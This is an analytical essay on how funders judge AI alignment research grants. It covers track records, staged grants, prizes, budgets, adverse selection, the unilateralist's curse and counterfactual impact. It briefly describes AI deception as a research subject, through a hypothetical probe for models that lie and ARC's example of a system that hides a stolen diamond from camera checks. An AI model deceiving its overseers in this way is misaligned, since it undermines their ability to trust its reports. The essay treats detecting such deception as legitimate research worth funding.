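When funders can't judge a plan, they can look at the quality of the applicant's earlier writing. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) explains several such decisions in its *May 2021* (2021) grant report. It gave $35,000 to John Wentworth, an independent researcher, to test the "natural abstraction hypothesis", the idea that people and AI models tend to arrive at similar concepts because those concepts reflect natural features of the world. Four of the six fund managers gave the application the highest possible score. Evan Hubinger, who investigated it, liked the project but would have supported Wentworth even if he hadn't, because he thought researchers who have done good work should get "a sort of tenure" and feel free to follow ideas that others doubt.

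Later that year, Hubinger recommended another $50,000 for six months of research without a specified project, as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report in *December 2021* (2021). The fund sent the recommendation to a private donor because it thought a charity might not be able to pay for such open-ended work.

Other managers backed research they found unconvincing. Oliver Habryka doubted that Alexander Turner's work on limiting an AI system's side effects would help much with the core problems of alignment. He still recommended a first grant in 2019 because he thought Turner's way of working was exemplary and because researchers he trusted were excited about the results. By 2021, when Turner received a third grant, Habryka was still sceptical, but Turner's results had made him more open to the approach.

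Adam Gleave explained more clearly what a conceptual project could achieve without fully succeeding. Adam Shimi wanted to formalise goal-directedness, or what it means for a system to pursue a goal, as part of a year of independent research costing $60,000. Gleave doubted that anyone would find a definition that everybody accepted, but thought that trying would expose assumptions researchers hadn't noticed they were making. Shimi's earlier papers, on distributed computing, had only six citations in total. A literature review on goal-directedness was more useful evidence, which Gleave could read and judge. Shimi also had about an hour a week of informal mentoring from Hubinger, who took no part in the vote.

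This kind of trust in a researcher can lead grantmakers to fund the researcher's collaborators on weaker evidence. LTFF gave David Reber $3,273 to build a demonstration of a cautious learning agent, although Hubinger suspected that the theory's guarantees would fail for deep learning. The grant was made partly because Reber would be working with Michael Cohen, whose record the managers trusted. Habryka recommended $45,000 for Aysajan Eziz to spend nine months as Wentworth's apprentice, despite having little information about Eziz. If the managers were wrong about Wentworth, they would have been wrong about both his grant and Eziz's. Hubinger also cited Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski's enthusiasm for Wentworth. Hubinger, Garrabrant and Demski all worked at MIRI, so their agreement may have reflected a shared view of which questions matter.

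Judging by past work also excludes people who have none. The cheapest solution is to pay a newcomer to produce some. LTFF gave Marc-Everin Carauleanu, who had little record in alignment, $2,491 to write about what alignment researchers might learn from the evolution of altruism. A funder could make 20 grants of that size with the $50,000 that Wentworth received, and then read the results.

### Questions a theorist can answer in advance

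A theorist who wants to define when a model represents a statement as false can't promise a result, but can describe the problem precisely enough for someone else to attempt it. The description should specify what information the definition may use (the model's internal activity, for example, or only its answers) and which easy solutions don't count. If the theorist can't do this, the funder may still want to pay for a few months of work on formulating the problem, but shouldn't pay for two years of work on solving it. A precisely stated problem may still be unimportant. MIRI stated its properties for mathematical reasoning exactly, but a reviewer still asked why anyone should want them.

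The theorist can also list simple cases that the definition must handle and commit to the right answers beforehand. For example, a model that plays a lying character in a story is not deceiving the user. A model that repeats a common misconception from its training data is mistaken, but one that gives the correct answer to an expert and the misconception to a novice may be lying to the novice. The funder should withhold a few cases, because a clever theorist can fit a definition to any published list.

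One reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" similarly wanted natural examples in which the new algorithm gave sensible probabilities and older ones did not. Soares agreed that the lack of such examples was a weakness. Examples show whether a theory does what its inventor says, but they can't establish that it will matter. For example, an adviser liked Fallenstein and Kumar's model problem, in which an operating system can rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. The adviser still doubted that practical AI systems would face the difficulty it illustrated.

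Conversation can reveal reasoning that a paper leaves out. In Open Philanthropy's reviews, the adviser who read the paper on delays talked with other reviewers and then added a note about how logical uncertainty might matter for systems that meet situations unlike their training data, a connection the adviser had not previously appreciated. The adviser still rated the paper no higher than "no special claim to relevance". Soares had likewise expected an afternoon of discussion to improve the advisers' opinion of the self-checking software only a little.

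Live questioning therefore seems better at correcting misunderstandings than at producing agreement, and it favours people who speak fluently. A good use of the hour is to give the theorist an unfamiliar case and ask what the current best definition implies about it. Dewey's 100 hours were reasonable when Open Philanthropy was considering up to $3 million, but would be unreasonable for a $35,000 grant.

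The hardest thing to ask a theorist for is a condition under which they would give up. In 2016, Open Philanthropy said that after two years it would probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case for MIRI's theoretical research, impressive results from its newer machine learning work, or some other positive impact. Almost any good news could have met one of these conditions. An agreement with the theorist could be much more specific. For example, it could say that the work will stop if, after nine months, no candidate definition gives the right answer in at least eight of ten agreed cases. The threshold is arbitrary, and a definition that fails instructively might deserve more time. But a theorist who wants to continue would then have to explain what the failure taught them, and the funder could compare that explanation with the original plan.

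### A grant in two stages

Open Philanthropy expected to consider planning grants of three or six months for new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Grantees would use the time to write a fuller proposal, talk to advisers, look for partners, and occasionally run a small pilot. The funder could then decide about the full project with more information.

A funder could apply the same idea to the theorist's $240,000 request by granting $40,000 for four months, then $200,000 if a review goes well. If the project has a 10% chance of producing a definition worth $1.5 million to the funder and is otherwise worth nothing, paying for everything at once would bring an expected benefit of $150,000, which is less than the cost.

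Now suppose the review approves 80% of the projects that would succeed and 20% of those that would fail. The chance of approval is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, so the expected cost is $40,000 + 0.26 × $200,000 = $92,000. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.8 × $1.5 million = $120,000. An approved project has a 31% chance of success (0.08 ÷ 0.26), which easily justifies the second payment. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a weaker review that approves 60% of the projects that would succeed and 40% of those that would fail.

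| | Whole grant at once | Two stages, good review | Two stages, weak review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $240,000 | $92,000 | $124,000 |
| Expected benefit | $150,000 | $120,000 | $90,000 |
| Difference | −$90,000 | +$28,000 | −$34,000 |

Splitting the grant turns a bad bet into a good one only if four months of work produce something reviewers can judge, so the test cases and the precise statement of the problem matter so much. If reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not the theorist had made progress, as MIRI predicted of its own reviewers, the funder would learn nothing from spending the $40,000.

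Short grants also change the work, because a theorist who faces a review in month four has a reason to choose a question with a quick answer and spend part of the time writing for the reviewers. Open Philanthropy thought that its main questions about MIRI would take longer to answer, and that recurring support would help MIRI plan. A funder could reduce the pressure by promising a few months' salary after an unfavourable review, so the theorist could finish the work or find another job. If that cost $20,000, it would add about $15,000 to the expected cost with the good review (0.74 × $20,000) and leave a gain of about $13,000.

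### Prizes

With a prize, the funder pays after seeing the result, so it doesn't have to predict who will succeed. MIRI told Open Philanthropy that it would like to put $5 million into prizes for open technical questions in AI safety, but only with money beyond what it needed for its own researchers and staff. Putting salaries first made sense because a prize doesn't support people while they work, so it mostly attracts those who already have a job or savings. Competitors can also put in more time than the prize is worth. If 20 people each spend $30,000 worth of time competing for $200,000, they put $600,000 worth of time into one problem.

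Prizes also need a clear problem and judges who can recognise a good answer, so they suit the later stages of conceptual work better than the search for the right question. The Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research non-profit, partly worked around these limits in its 2022 contest on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check. In the main example, an AI system guards a diamond. If a thief tricks the camera, the picture still looks fine, but the system may know that the diamond is gone. Entrants proposed ways to train the system to answer honestly, and the judges looked for situations in which each proposal would fail. The center also paid for promising partial ideas, because it didn't expect anyone to solve the problem in a few weeks.

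## Checking the team, the budget and possible harm

Most grants pay for work that hasn't been done yet, so the funder has to decide whether the team can do it. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, an essay by a part-time LTFF manager, reports that when the fund rejected a project it had seriously considered, the reason was usually the applicant. Either the applicant seemed to lack general competence or the skills for that particular project, or the fund had misjudged them.

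### The team

*Some ways I think about evaluating grant applications* describes some basic checks used by an evaluator for SFF and for ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander. The evaluator first makes sure that the applicant is a real person with a roughly suitable professional profile, because some people invent identities. The evaluator then looks for concrete accomplishments, preferably with links to the work. The evaluator's rule of thumb is that almost every qualified applicant for a research grant either has a doctorate and a research job or is studying for a doctorate. An alignment funder that applied this rule strictly would turn away independent researchers such as John Wentworth.

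Early results are often better evidence than credentials. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Alexander announced $50,000 for Markus Englund's software for detecting fabricated data. Englund had already built the tool, scanned 92 published papers and found irregularities in five. The deception-probe team could train a rough probe on a small public model before applying. This would show that it can do the basic engineering, though not that the method works on larger models.

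Outside experts can check claims that the grantmaker can't. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, an LTFF manager's anonymised list of rejections, describes an academic who presented an idea as a new line of research. Nobody at the fund knew the subject, so the manager asked a respected scientist in an adjacent field, who said the idea was a common line of inquiry there.

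According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a typical investigation lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. In interviews, the investigator asks what difficulties the team expects and what it would do with different amounts of money. Levine (2019), in *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant*, suggests that investigators also imagine a thoughtful friend who expects the grant to achieve nothing, then write down the friend's argument and explain why it isn't decisive. For the probe, the friend might object that a model trained to lie in a laboratory differs too much from one that learned to lie by itself. A well-prepared team will already have a way to test that objection in mind.

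If an applicant has no track record, the funder can pay for a small trial. The probe team might get $15,000 to reproduce a published probe within three months and test it on one new kind of lie. The results of a first grant can help the funder judge a second application. Perhaps the most common reason for rejection on the LTFF manager's list was that an earlier grant had produced mediocre results. Another rejected applicant had produced no results, not even negative ones, and never explained why.

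### The budget

A budget shows whether the team has worked out what its plan requires. Suppose the probe team divides its $400,000 into $320,000 for salaries, $40,000 for computing and $40,000 for the university's overheads. The plan depends on testing the probe on larger models, so the evaluator should ask what that test costs before arguing about salaries. If the computing for that test costs $100,000, the team can't carry out the most informative part of its proposal on this budget.

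The overheads are also too high for some funders. Coefficient Giving's *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions* limits universities' indirect costs to 10% of direct costs, which would be $36,000 here, and usually limits other organisations to 15%. A university that normally charged 50% would expect $180,000 and might refuse the grant. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy said it could sometimes structure a grant as a gift, because some universities waive overheads on donations.

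UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* says UK AISI will cover all eligible costs and requires only a rough estimate at the first stage. But UK AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee reports on its milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional circumstances. A new non-profit may not have the cash to cover a month's salaries while it waits, though a university easily can.

A request can also be too small. Alexander called one $5,000 request "suspiciously-low" and paid it in full. Levine thinks many applicants ask for what they guess a funder will approve, without working out what they could do with more money.

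### Changing the proposal

A grantmaker who likes part of a proposal can try to improve the rest. Open Philanthropy's staff sometimes asked applicants what they would do with twice the money, and Levine reports that this often led to a much better grant. One University of Washington proposal began as work on a universal flu vaccine and grew to include a computational system for designing proteins, which could have many more uses. Jake Mendel's grant to Jason Gross also began as a much smaller request.

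Grantmakers can also narrow a project. At Coefficient Giving, the investigator occasionally suggests a narrower focus, or money for another hire, after internal discussion. For example, the probe team might drop a planned software product and spend the money on larger models.

Funders can attach conditions to a grant to address particular risks. If a project depends on one researcher inside a large university, the funder can require that person to stay in charge. Longer grants make it easier to recruit, which is why Open Philanthropy gave the new Center for Security and Emerging Technology five years of funding. But Levine considers two or three years enough for many small organisations. When Coefficient Giving decides not to renew a grant, it often funds one more year at the same annual level so that staff have time to find other work.

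*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, a 2026 essay of advice for new grantmakers, points out that projects try to please their funders, so a grantmaker with a wrong opinion can destroy a lot of value just by expressing it. Levine advises staff to doubt their urge to direct the work, because grantees usually know their field better. A grantmaker can probably help more with budgets, hiring and grant length than with the research question. A grantmaker who wants to add something to a project can ask whether the team would drop it at once if the money were unrestricted. If so, the addition needs a very good justification.

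### When other funders have said no

Rejected applicants try other funders, who may not know about the rejection. If well-informed funders fund the best projects first, the projects that still need money will be worse than average, a problem called adverse selection.

In one case on the LTFF manager's list, another funder had rejected an applicant and, when asked, described serious doubts about the project leader's competence in a sensitive field. Some donors told a different LTFF manager that they had funded projects because they were confident LTFF would do so and they could act faster. LTFF had already rejected several of those projects. Many of the projects on the list later found funding elsewhere. The first manager changed some details and merged some cases, so the list can't be used to estimate how common such cases are. When LTFF rejected a project, it was usually because the expected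 results didn't justify the cost.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a hidden refusal should matter. After reading the probe proposal, a funder gives it a 40% chance of being good. Another funder, with inside information, approves 70% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones. If that funder refused this one, the chance that it is good falls to

0.4 × 0.3 / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.20

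But the funder reading the proposal now may not know whether anyone refused it. If there is a 50% chance that the other funder assessed it, a good proposal will still be looking for money 65% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) and a bad one 90% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8). So the estimate should already fall to

0.4 × 0.65 / (0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.325

The last column of the table assumes that a good project would be worth $1.2 million to the funder and a bad one nothing.

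| What the funder knows | Chance that the project is good | Expected value of the $400,000 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else has assessed it | 40% | $480,000 |
| Another funder may have refused it | 32.5% | $390,000 |
| Another funder refused it | 20% | $240,000 |
| Two funders refused it independently | 9% | $103,000 |

If the funder doesn't ask whether anyone else has assessed the proposal, declining is slightly better than funding it. There is a 62.5% chance that nobody else has assessed it, in which case the grant would bring a surplus of $80,000. A phone call to find out is therefore worth about $50,000 (62.5% of $80,000).

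When another funder has refused a proposal, its reason matters as much as the refusal. ACX Grants turned down 612 of 654 applications in 2025, some because it lacked money, had a conflict of interest or couldn't evaluate the idea in enough depth. If the other funder refused only because it had run out of money, the estimate for the probe should stay at 40%.

### Whether to share rejections

Funders could avoid much of this guesswork by publishing their refusals, but the LTFF manager gives several reasons not to. Some judgements depend on private information, and writing them up takes time. Public criticism could hurt people with little power and discourage good applicants. Other funders might also copy a highly subjective decision, so one mistaken rejection could lead to several more.

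Private enquiries avoid most of these problems. The funder can ask applicants where else they have applied, then ask those funders whether they know anything important. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* also recommends this, but warns that some of what the other funder knows may be secret. A funder that has an objection should at least say whether it concerns the research, the applicant or the funder's own limits.

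Some grantmakers share their assessments more openly. The regrantor who wrote *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* posted critical comments on Manifund, where other funders could read them. The regrantor also supported two projects that Open Philanthropy had more or less passed on, but did so knowing about the refusals and disagreeing with them, which is very different from never having heard of them. On *Lightcone Commons*, funders and evaluators can by default see the order in which each evaluator would fund projects, though evaluators can restrict who reads their reasons.

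### The most optimistic funder

Adverse selection mainly costs the funder money. A harmful project also harms other people, and a single funder is enough to make it happen. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several well-meaning people can each take an action alone and their estimates of its value differ, the person with the highest estimate decides whether it happens.

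In their model, each estimate is the action's true value *V* plus an independent random error. If *V* is negative, the chance that at least one of *N* people thinks it is positive is

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*. Let *V* be −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single funder would then back the harmful project 16% of the time. With four funders, the chance that at least one backs it is about 50%, and with eight it is 75%. None of them has to be biased or careless.

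Funders can correct for this by requiring a higher estimated value from projects that others could also fund. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if the true values of projects are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, two funders should each act only on estimates above 0.54, and four only on estimates above 1. This assumes that all funders follow the same rule and know how many others are deciding, which is seldom true in practice. Comparing estimates is simpler. If four funders averaged theirs, the chance of backing the project with a value of −1 would fall from 50% to about 2%, provided their errors were independent.

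Vetoes create the opposite problem. If any of four managers can block a project with a true value of +1, there is again about a 50% chance that at least one will do so by mistake. LTFF gave every manager a veto in 2019, so it was exposed to this error.

An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) summarises one remedy as "comply in action, defy in thought". A funder following this advice could still believe that a project is good but decline to fund it because most informed colleagues think it is harmful.

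*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disagrees, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Grantmaking also has counterexamples, such as the ARM Fund team's early support for Robert Miles's videos. Deferring to other funders makes most sense when a project could do serious harm. If the worst outcome is wasted money and funders all wait for agreement, the field will lose many of its unusual projects.

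### Judging possible harm

How careful a funder should be depends on how bad the worst projects are. In a reply to the LTFF manager, someone from Manifund compared two imaginary sets of 100 projects. The first set has one project worth +1,000, four worth −100 and 95 worth about nothing. Funding everything would do 600 units of good before costs, and strict screening might reject the one great success. The second set has two projects worth +1,000 and three worth −1,000, so funding everything would do 1,000 units of harm.

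The commenter thought that alignment funding was closer to the first set, since the best projects often look unpromising. They gave the example of Manifold, the prediction-market company that Manifund grew out of, which won an ACX grant although two other programmes turned it down. But Manifold's success is little guide to how much harm a bad alignment project could do. Another commenter pointed out that a start-up investor can lose only the investment, whereas a grant can do damage far greater than the amount granted.

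The ARM Fund is particularly concerned about work that speeds up AI progress, which leaves less time to reduce the risks. Such work can be hard to distinguish from safety research. LTFF rejected one application, despite several endorsements, because its managers couldn't tell how the work differed from other research on making AI more capable. An evaluator can ask who would use the result first, and whether an AI company would pay for the work anyway because it improves a product. A company would be less likely to build a product around the deception probe than around a training method that also made its models better at long tasks.

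When Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) called for proposals for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, it published its assessment of the risk that the projects would advance AI capabilities. They might produce useful training data or encourage companies to compete on benchmarks. The foundation still expected the call to do more good than harm, because the planned spending was modest ($8–10 million) and the projects would apply existing models rather than fundamentally improve them. It also worded the call so that it wouldn't encourage abilities that could help models act autonomously or deceive people. These arguments are sensible, but the foundation didn't estimate the risk. The argument about scale is the weakest, because a small project can have a large effect if a big company builds on it.

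Researchers who test safeguards may discover attacks that work on deployed systems, and any member of the team can reveal them, so the unilateralist's curse applies inside a project as well as among funders. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas describe how a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for misuse after two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons. Before paying, an alignment funder can agree with the team on who will decide about publication and which companies will hear about the findings first. However, other researchers can't build on or correct work that is kept secret.

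A grant can also damage the field's reputation. The ARM Fund tries to avoid projects that make dangerous AI look safer than it is ("safety-washing"), and people who might commit academic fraud or make it harder for others to criticise ideas. Clumsy public campaigning could also turn people against the field. Reputational harm is easy to imagine but hard to measure, so a cautious evaluator can cite it against almost any unfamiliar project. The LTFF manager describes worrying about an applicant's past, only to learn that another funder had already funded the applicant, apparently without making the same checks. None of the worries came true, and the manager cites the case as an example of how harmful too much caution can be.

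### Vetoes and legal limits

At Coefficient Giving, senior staff can stop a grant before conditional approval, although some of them have small budgets for grants that skip the standard process. At SFF, Survival and Flourishing Corp can refuse to handle a grant.

On Lightcone Commons, evaluators can recommend any project, and neither they nor funders can block another funder's grant. The platform's non-profit and company can refuse to process a payment, but the funder can then send the money directly. Anyone who thinks a project is dangerous therefore has to persuade every funder who might support it. The first round's tentative list had eight funders, and the model gives eight funders a 75% chance of backing a moderately harmful project. The real chance should be lower because funders can read one another's evaluations, but only if critics write down their objections and share them. Funders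 who give individuals a budget for immediate grants can review each grant themselves, have staff run through a checklist, or let the money go out without review.

Legal checks usually come last and seldom stop a grant. Coefficient Giving recommends most grants to a partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which does the legal due diligence and makes the payment. More than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient conditionally approved have received funding, and most of the exceptions were at the grantee's request. Almost all the applications that the ARM Fund approves also pass a separate review that covers charity law.

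These pass rates understate how much the law matters, because grantmakers learn which proposals will cause trouble and stop considering them. Before LTFF closed, some of the grants its head most wanted to make were for individuals, companies or work close to policy and advocacy. These grants took disproportionate time and created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity behind the fund. Over time, the head adjusted what they would consider to fit what the charity could handle. A project LTFF avoided for this reason would reach the next funder without a grant, even though nobody had found fault with the research.

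Lightcone Commons can pay individuals and companies as well as charities, but Oliver Habryka warned applicants that sending money to Russia or India is almost impossible. A commenter in India replied that the country's rules on foreign contributions don't cover payments for services, so a funder might be able to hire a researcher there under a contract instead of making a grant. Habryka said he would look into it.

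## Counterfactual impact, funging and leverage

A proposal can pass every check on the team, the budget and possible harm and still be a poor use of money, because somebody else might have paid for it. To allow for this, a funder needs three numbers: the value of the project (*V*), the chance that another funder would have paid for it (*p*), and the value of whatever that funder does with the money it saves (*U*). The counterfactual impact of the grant is then

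impact = (1 − *p*)*V* + *pU*

The first term covers the case where nobody else would have funded the project, so the grant adds the whole project. The second covers funging, where another funder would have paid for the project anyway, so the grant in effect pays for that funder's next choice.

### When the better project loses

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects that cost the same. The first is worth 10 units and has a 60% chance of finding another funder. The second is worth 8 and has a 10% chance. If the other funder's next choice is worth 6, a grant to the first project has an impact of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6, and a grant to the second has an impact of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.8. The funder should therefore choose the second project, even though the first is worth more.

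The result is close, and it depends on *U*:

| Value of the other funder's next choice (*U*) | Impact with *V* = 10, *p* = 0.6 | Impact with *V* = 8, *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| 9 | 9.4 | 8.1 |

The two grants are equally valuable when *U* is 6.4. Above that, the grant to the better project is more valuable, because the other funder uses the saved money so well that displacing it loses little value.

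A funder with enough money for everything above its bar has an easier decision. The impact always lies between *V* and *U*, so if the other funder's next choice also meets the bar, funging can't push a good project below it. Funging matters when the saved money would go to something much worse. With a bar of 7, a project with *V* = 10, *p* = 0.7 and *U* = 2 has an impact of 4.4, so the funder should leave it to others and accept a 30% chance that nobody funds it.

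*U* can be very low if the other funder wouldn't spend the money at all. *Calculating how much small donors funge with money* gives Open Philanthropy about a 20% chance of meeting its 2022 plan to spend 8–10% of the relevant assets each year on charities like those GiveWell recommends, and estimates its past spending at 2–5%. These figures concern global health and rest partly on guesses about Dustin Moskovitz's wealth. But an alignment funder short of staff may also leave saved money in the bank until a grantmaker has time to spend it.

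Estimates of *V* and *p* also tend to rise together, because another funder's interest suggests that a project is good, just as its refusal suggests adverse selection. A funder that learns of this interest might raise its estimate of *V* from 8 to 10 and *p* from 0.1 to 0.6. With *U* = 6, the grant's estimated impact would then fall slightly, from 7.8 to 7.6, even though the project looks better.

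### Projects that would go ahead unpaid, smaller or later

Some researchers will do part of the work even if no funder pays. If that reduced version has a value of *R*, the formula becomes

impact = (1 − *p*)(*V* − *R*) + *pU*

If the second project's applicant would have done half of the work in the evenings without the grant, *R* is 4 and the impact falls from 7.8 to 0.9 × 4 + 0.6 = 4.2.

The same calculation applies to a delay. If the applicant would have found the time a year later, and the delay would reduce the project's value by a quarter, *R* is 6 and the impact is only 2.4. The loss from delay is larger for a funder that expects transformative AI soon, since late results may be useless.

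Asking when something would have happened is often easier than asking who deserves the credit. In a discussion of *Triple counting impact in EA* (Joey, 2018), someone from 80,000 Hours said that it usually assumes a person would have made the same career change eventually, and counts only the 0.5 to 4 years by which its advice brought the change forward. Someone else had asked campaign groups what share of the credit they deserved for a new policy, and got answers such as 40%, which meant very little. Asking when the policy would have passed without them worked better.

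### How GiveWell counts other people's money

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that mainly recommends global health programmes, has changed its treatment of other funders' money twice. Its *Revisiting leverage* (2018) explains the methods with an imaginary charity that spends $5,000 on pills. This causes a government to spend $5,000 distributing them, and together they save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have used its $5,000 to save 250 lives.

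In 2011 GiveWell counted everyone's costs equally, which gives $10 per life. From 2014 to 2016 it discounted the government's costs by half, because the government's alternative use of the money was half as effective, which gives $7.50. Since 2017 it has counted only the charity's costs and subtracted the 250 lives the government would have saved anyway, which gives $5,000 for 750 lives, or about $6.67 each. A charity that claimed to have "leveraged" the government's $5,000 and didn't subtract those 250 lives would report $5 per life.

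An alignment funder can use the same subtraction. If its grant persuades a second funder to join, the first funder can count the whole project but must subtract the value of what the second would have supported instead. If that alternative is equally good, the grant has no meaningful leverage.

These adjustments can be large. Compared with counting all costs equally, the new method doubled the estimated cost-effectiveness of the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), a deworming charity that uses donated drugs, and cut the Against Malaria Foundation's by a fifth. GiveWell thought the last bednet distribution on the foundation's list had only a 40% chance of going unfunded if the foundation didn't pay for it.

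GiveWell's *The fungibility question* applies the method to preventive malaria medicine for children in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and in Togo. GiveWell estimated the chance that one of two large malaria funders would replace its funding at 20% in Sokoto and 65% in Togo. It valued the displaced money at about 14% of the malaria programme's value. If the programme is worth 1, the formula gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.83 for Sokoto and 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.14 = 0.44 for Togo. Funging alone would make the Togo grant about half as good as the Sokoto grant. GiveWell's full estimates were 30 times the value of cash transfers in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo, so other differences between the two places must matter too.

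One reader asked whether GiveWell had chosen the 20% and 65% figures arbitrarily. A staff member agreed that they were "necessarily subjective guesses", and said GiveWell had occasionally checked how many of the programmes it declined found money elsewhere. Another reader, Ben Millwood, pointed out that treating the other funder's alternative use of its money as worthless is cautious for funging, because it understates the grant's impact, but not for leverage, because it ignores a real loss.

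Alignment funders can guess *p* in similar ways. They can use the enquiries they make to guard against adverse selection, and they can look up what happened to proposals they rejected. But rejected proposals are weaker on average than accepted ones, so the share that later found funding probably understates *p* for the projects a funder wants to support.

### Funders waiting for each other

Asking other funders about their plans gives them a reason to hide those plans. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes two hypothetical donors, Alice and Bob, who would each pay the full cost of the same project. Whoever learns that the other will pay can spend their own money on something else.

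Suppose two donors each have $400,000. Each values the deception probe at 10, their own second choice at 6 and the other donor's second choice at 2.

| What the donors do | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice pays for the probe, Bob funds his second choice | 12 | 16 |
| Bob pays for the probe, Alice funds her second choice | 16 | 12 |
| They split the cost and spend the rest on their second choices | 14 | 14 |
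| Each expects the other to pay, and nobody does | 8 | 8 |

Both do badly in the last case, but each risks it for a chance at 16. If neither can see the other's decision, the stable outcome in this example is for each to pay with a probability of two-thirds, sharing the cost if both pay. The probe then goes unfunded one time in nine. Delay can also do harm before anyone decides, because the team may take other jobs.

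GiveWell prefers that Alice and Bob be honest and split the cost. Michelle Hutchinson suggested in a comment that they could do better by agreeing on the next best project. If they found one that both valued at 5, one could pay for the probe and the other for that project, and each would get 15. This only works when their values are fairly similar.

In 2014, a donor told GiveWell in confidence about plans to give SCI $1 million. GiveWell thought SCI could use at most $6.3 million, while the donor put the limit at $8.3 million. If GiveWell had made full use of the information, it would have steered its other donors elsewhere, and SCI would still have ended up with about $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet and given last, SCI would have had $7.3 million. GiveWell set its target halfway between, at $6.8 million, so that the donor lost only half of the gift's effect by disclosing the plan.

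The problem is harder when one funder is much larger than the rest. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three policies for Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna:

- It could wait until individuals had given and then fill whatever gap remained. The charities would get all they needed, but each individual's gift would only save Good Ventures money.
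- It could match individual gifts, which would encourage donors but let them decide how much Good Ventures spent and where.
- It could pay a fixed share of the gap whatever others did.

GiveWell chose to cover a fixed share of each funding gap, half in most cases, and recommended about $44.4 million, putting the most urgent needs first. Good Ventures dropped this approach in 2016 and now sets a budget instead. The economist S. Nageeb Ali told Open Philanthropy (2016) that filling every remaining gap would discourage other donors, though the effect might take a couple of years to appear. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* replied that leaving gaps on purpose treats other donors as opponents before they have done anything uncooperative.

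Splitting also has a more technical flaw. According to *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016), a fixed share protects small donors only if this year's gap disappears at the end of the year. Suppose a charity needs $10 million, any shortfall carries over, and the large funder pays half of the remaining gap each year. It pays $5 million in the first year. If small donors then add $1 million, the second year starts with a gap of $4 million instead of $5 million, and the large funder pays $2 million instead of $2.5 million. Half of the small donors' money has then displaced the large funder's. Over many years, the displaced amount approaches the full $1 million ($500,000 + $250,000 + $125,000 and so on).

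Small donors to alignment face the same problem with Coefficient Giving. If an alignment organisation gets most of its budget from Coefficient, it can ask Coefficient to cover any remaining gap at its next renewal. A gift that fills the gap this year may therefore partly pay for Coefficient's other grants next year. Whether that matters depends on *U*, and a donor who thinks highly of those other grants loses little.

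### Why two funders can both claim full credit

Suppose two funders agree to pay $200,000 each for the probe, and the team can't start with less than $400,000. If the project is worth 10, either funder can truthfully say that without its grant the world would have lost all 10. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* argues that both claims are correct but that adding them is a mistake. Each funder's impact is the difference between the real world and one in which only that funder is missing. To find their combined impact, we have to compare the real world with one in which both are missing, and that difference is also 10.

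Adding up the impact that each group claims can hide a bad investment. In the discussion of Joey, one commenter describes a research group that spends $6 and a fundraising group that spends $6 using the research, and together they raise $10. Because neither could have raised the $10 alone, each can claim all of it and report a $4 profit, but the donors who paid for both have lost $2. A donor considering only the fundraising group should give if the research will happen anyway, but a donor who pays for both should compare the total raised with the total spent.

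Funders can also choose the wrong project when each considers only their own counterfactual impact. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that needs all $2,000 and produces 15 units of impact, or each fund a solo project that produces 10. If Bob has committed to the joint project, Alice has more counterfactual impact by joining him (15) than by funding a solo project (10). But two solo projects would have produced 20 units in total, so Alice should try to change Bob's mind before she joins him.

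Some people prefer the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds over all the orders in which they could have joined. The two funders of the probe would get 5 each, so the credit adds up correctly. But *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* warns against using such shares to make decisions. If a project worth $1 billion needs $2 more to succeed, and the person who could give it would get a billionth of the credit, their share is worth only $1. A person deciding by that share would refuse to give the $2, and the project would fail.

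Shares can mislead in the opposite direction when more people contribute than the project needs. If 100 groups campaign for a policy that any 50 of them could have won, each might get a hundredth of the credit, even though removing any one would have changed nothing. Similarly, if two funders are each ready to pay for the whole probe, it would still be funded if either withdrew. A funder can reasonably report shares in its annual review, but it should use the counterfactual when deciding on a grant.

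### Whether matching money is real

Funders often promise to match other people's donations, which looks like leverage for everyone involved. The match is real for a donor if the matching money would not otherwise have gone to the same recipient. Even then, the donor has to subtract the impact that money would have had elsewhere.

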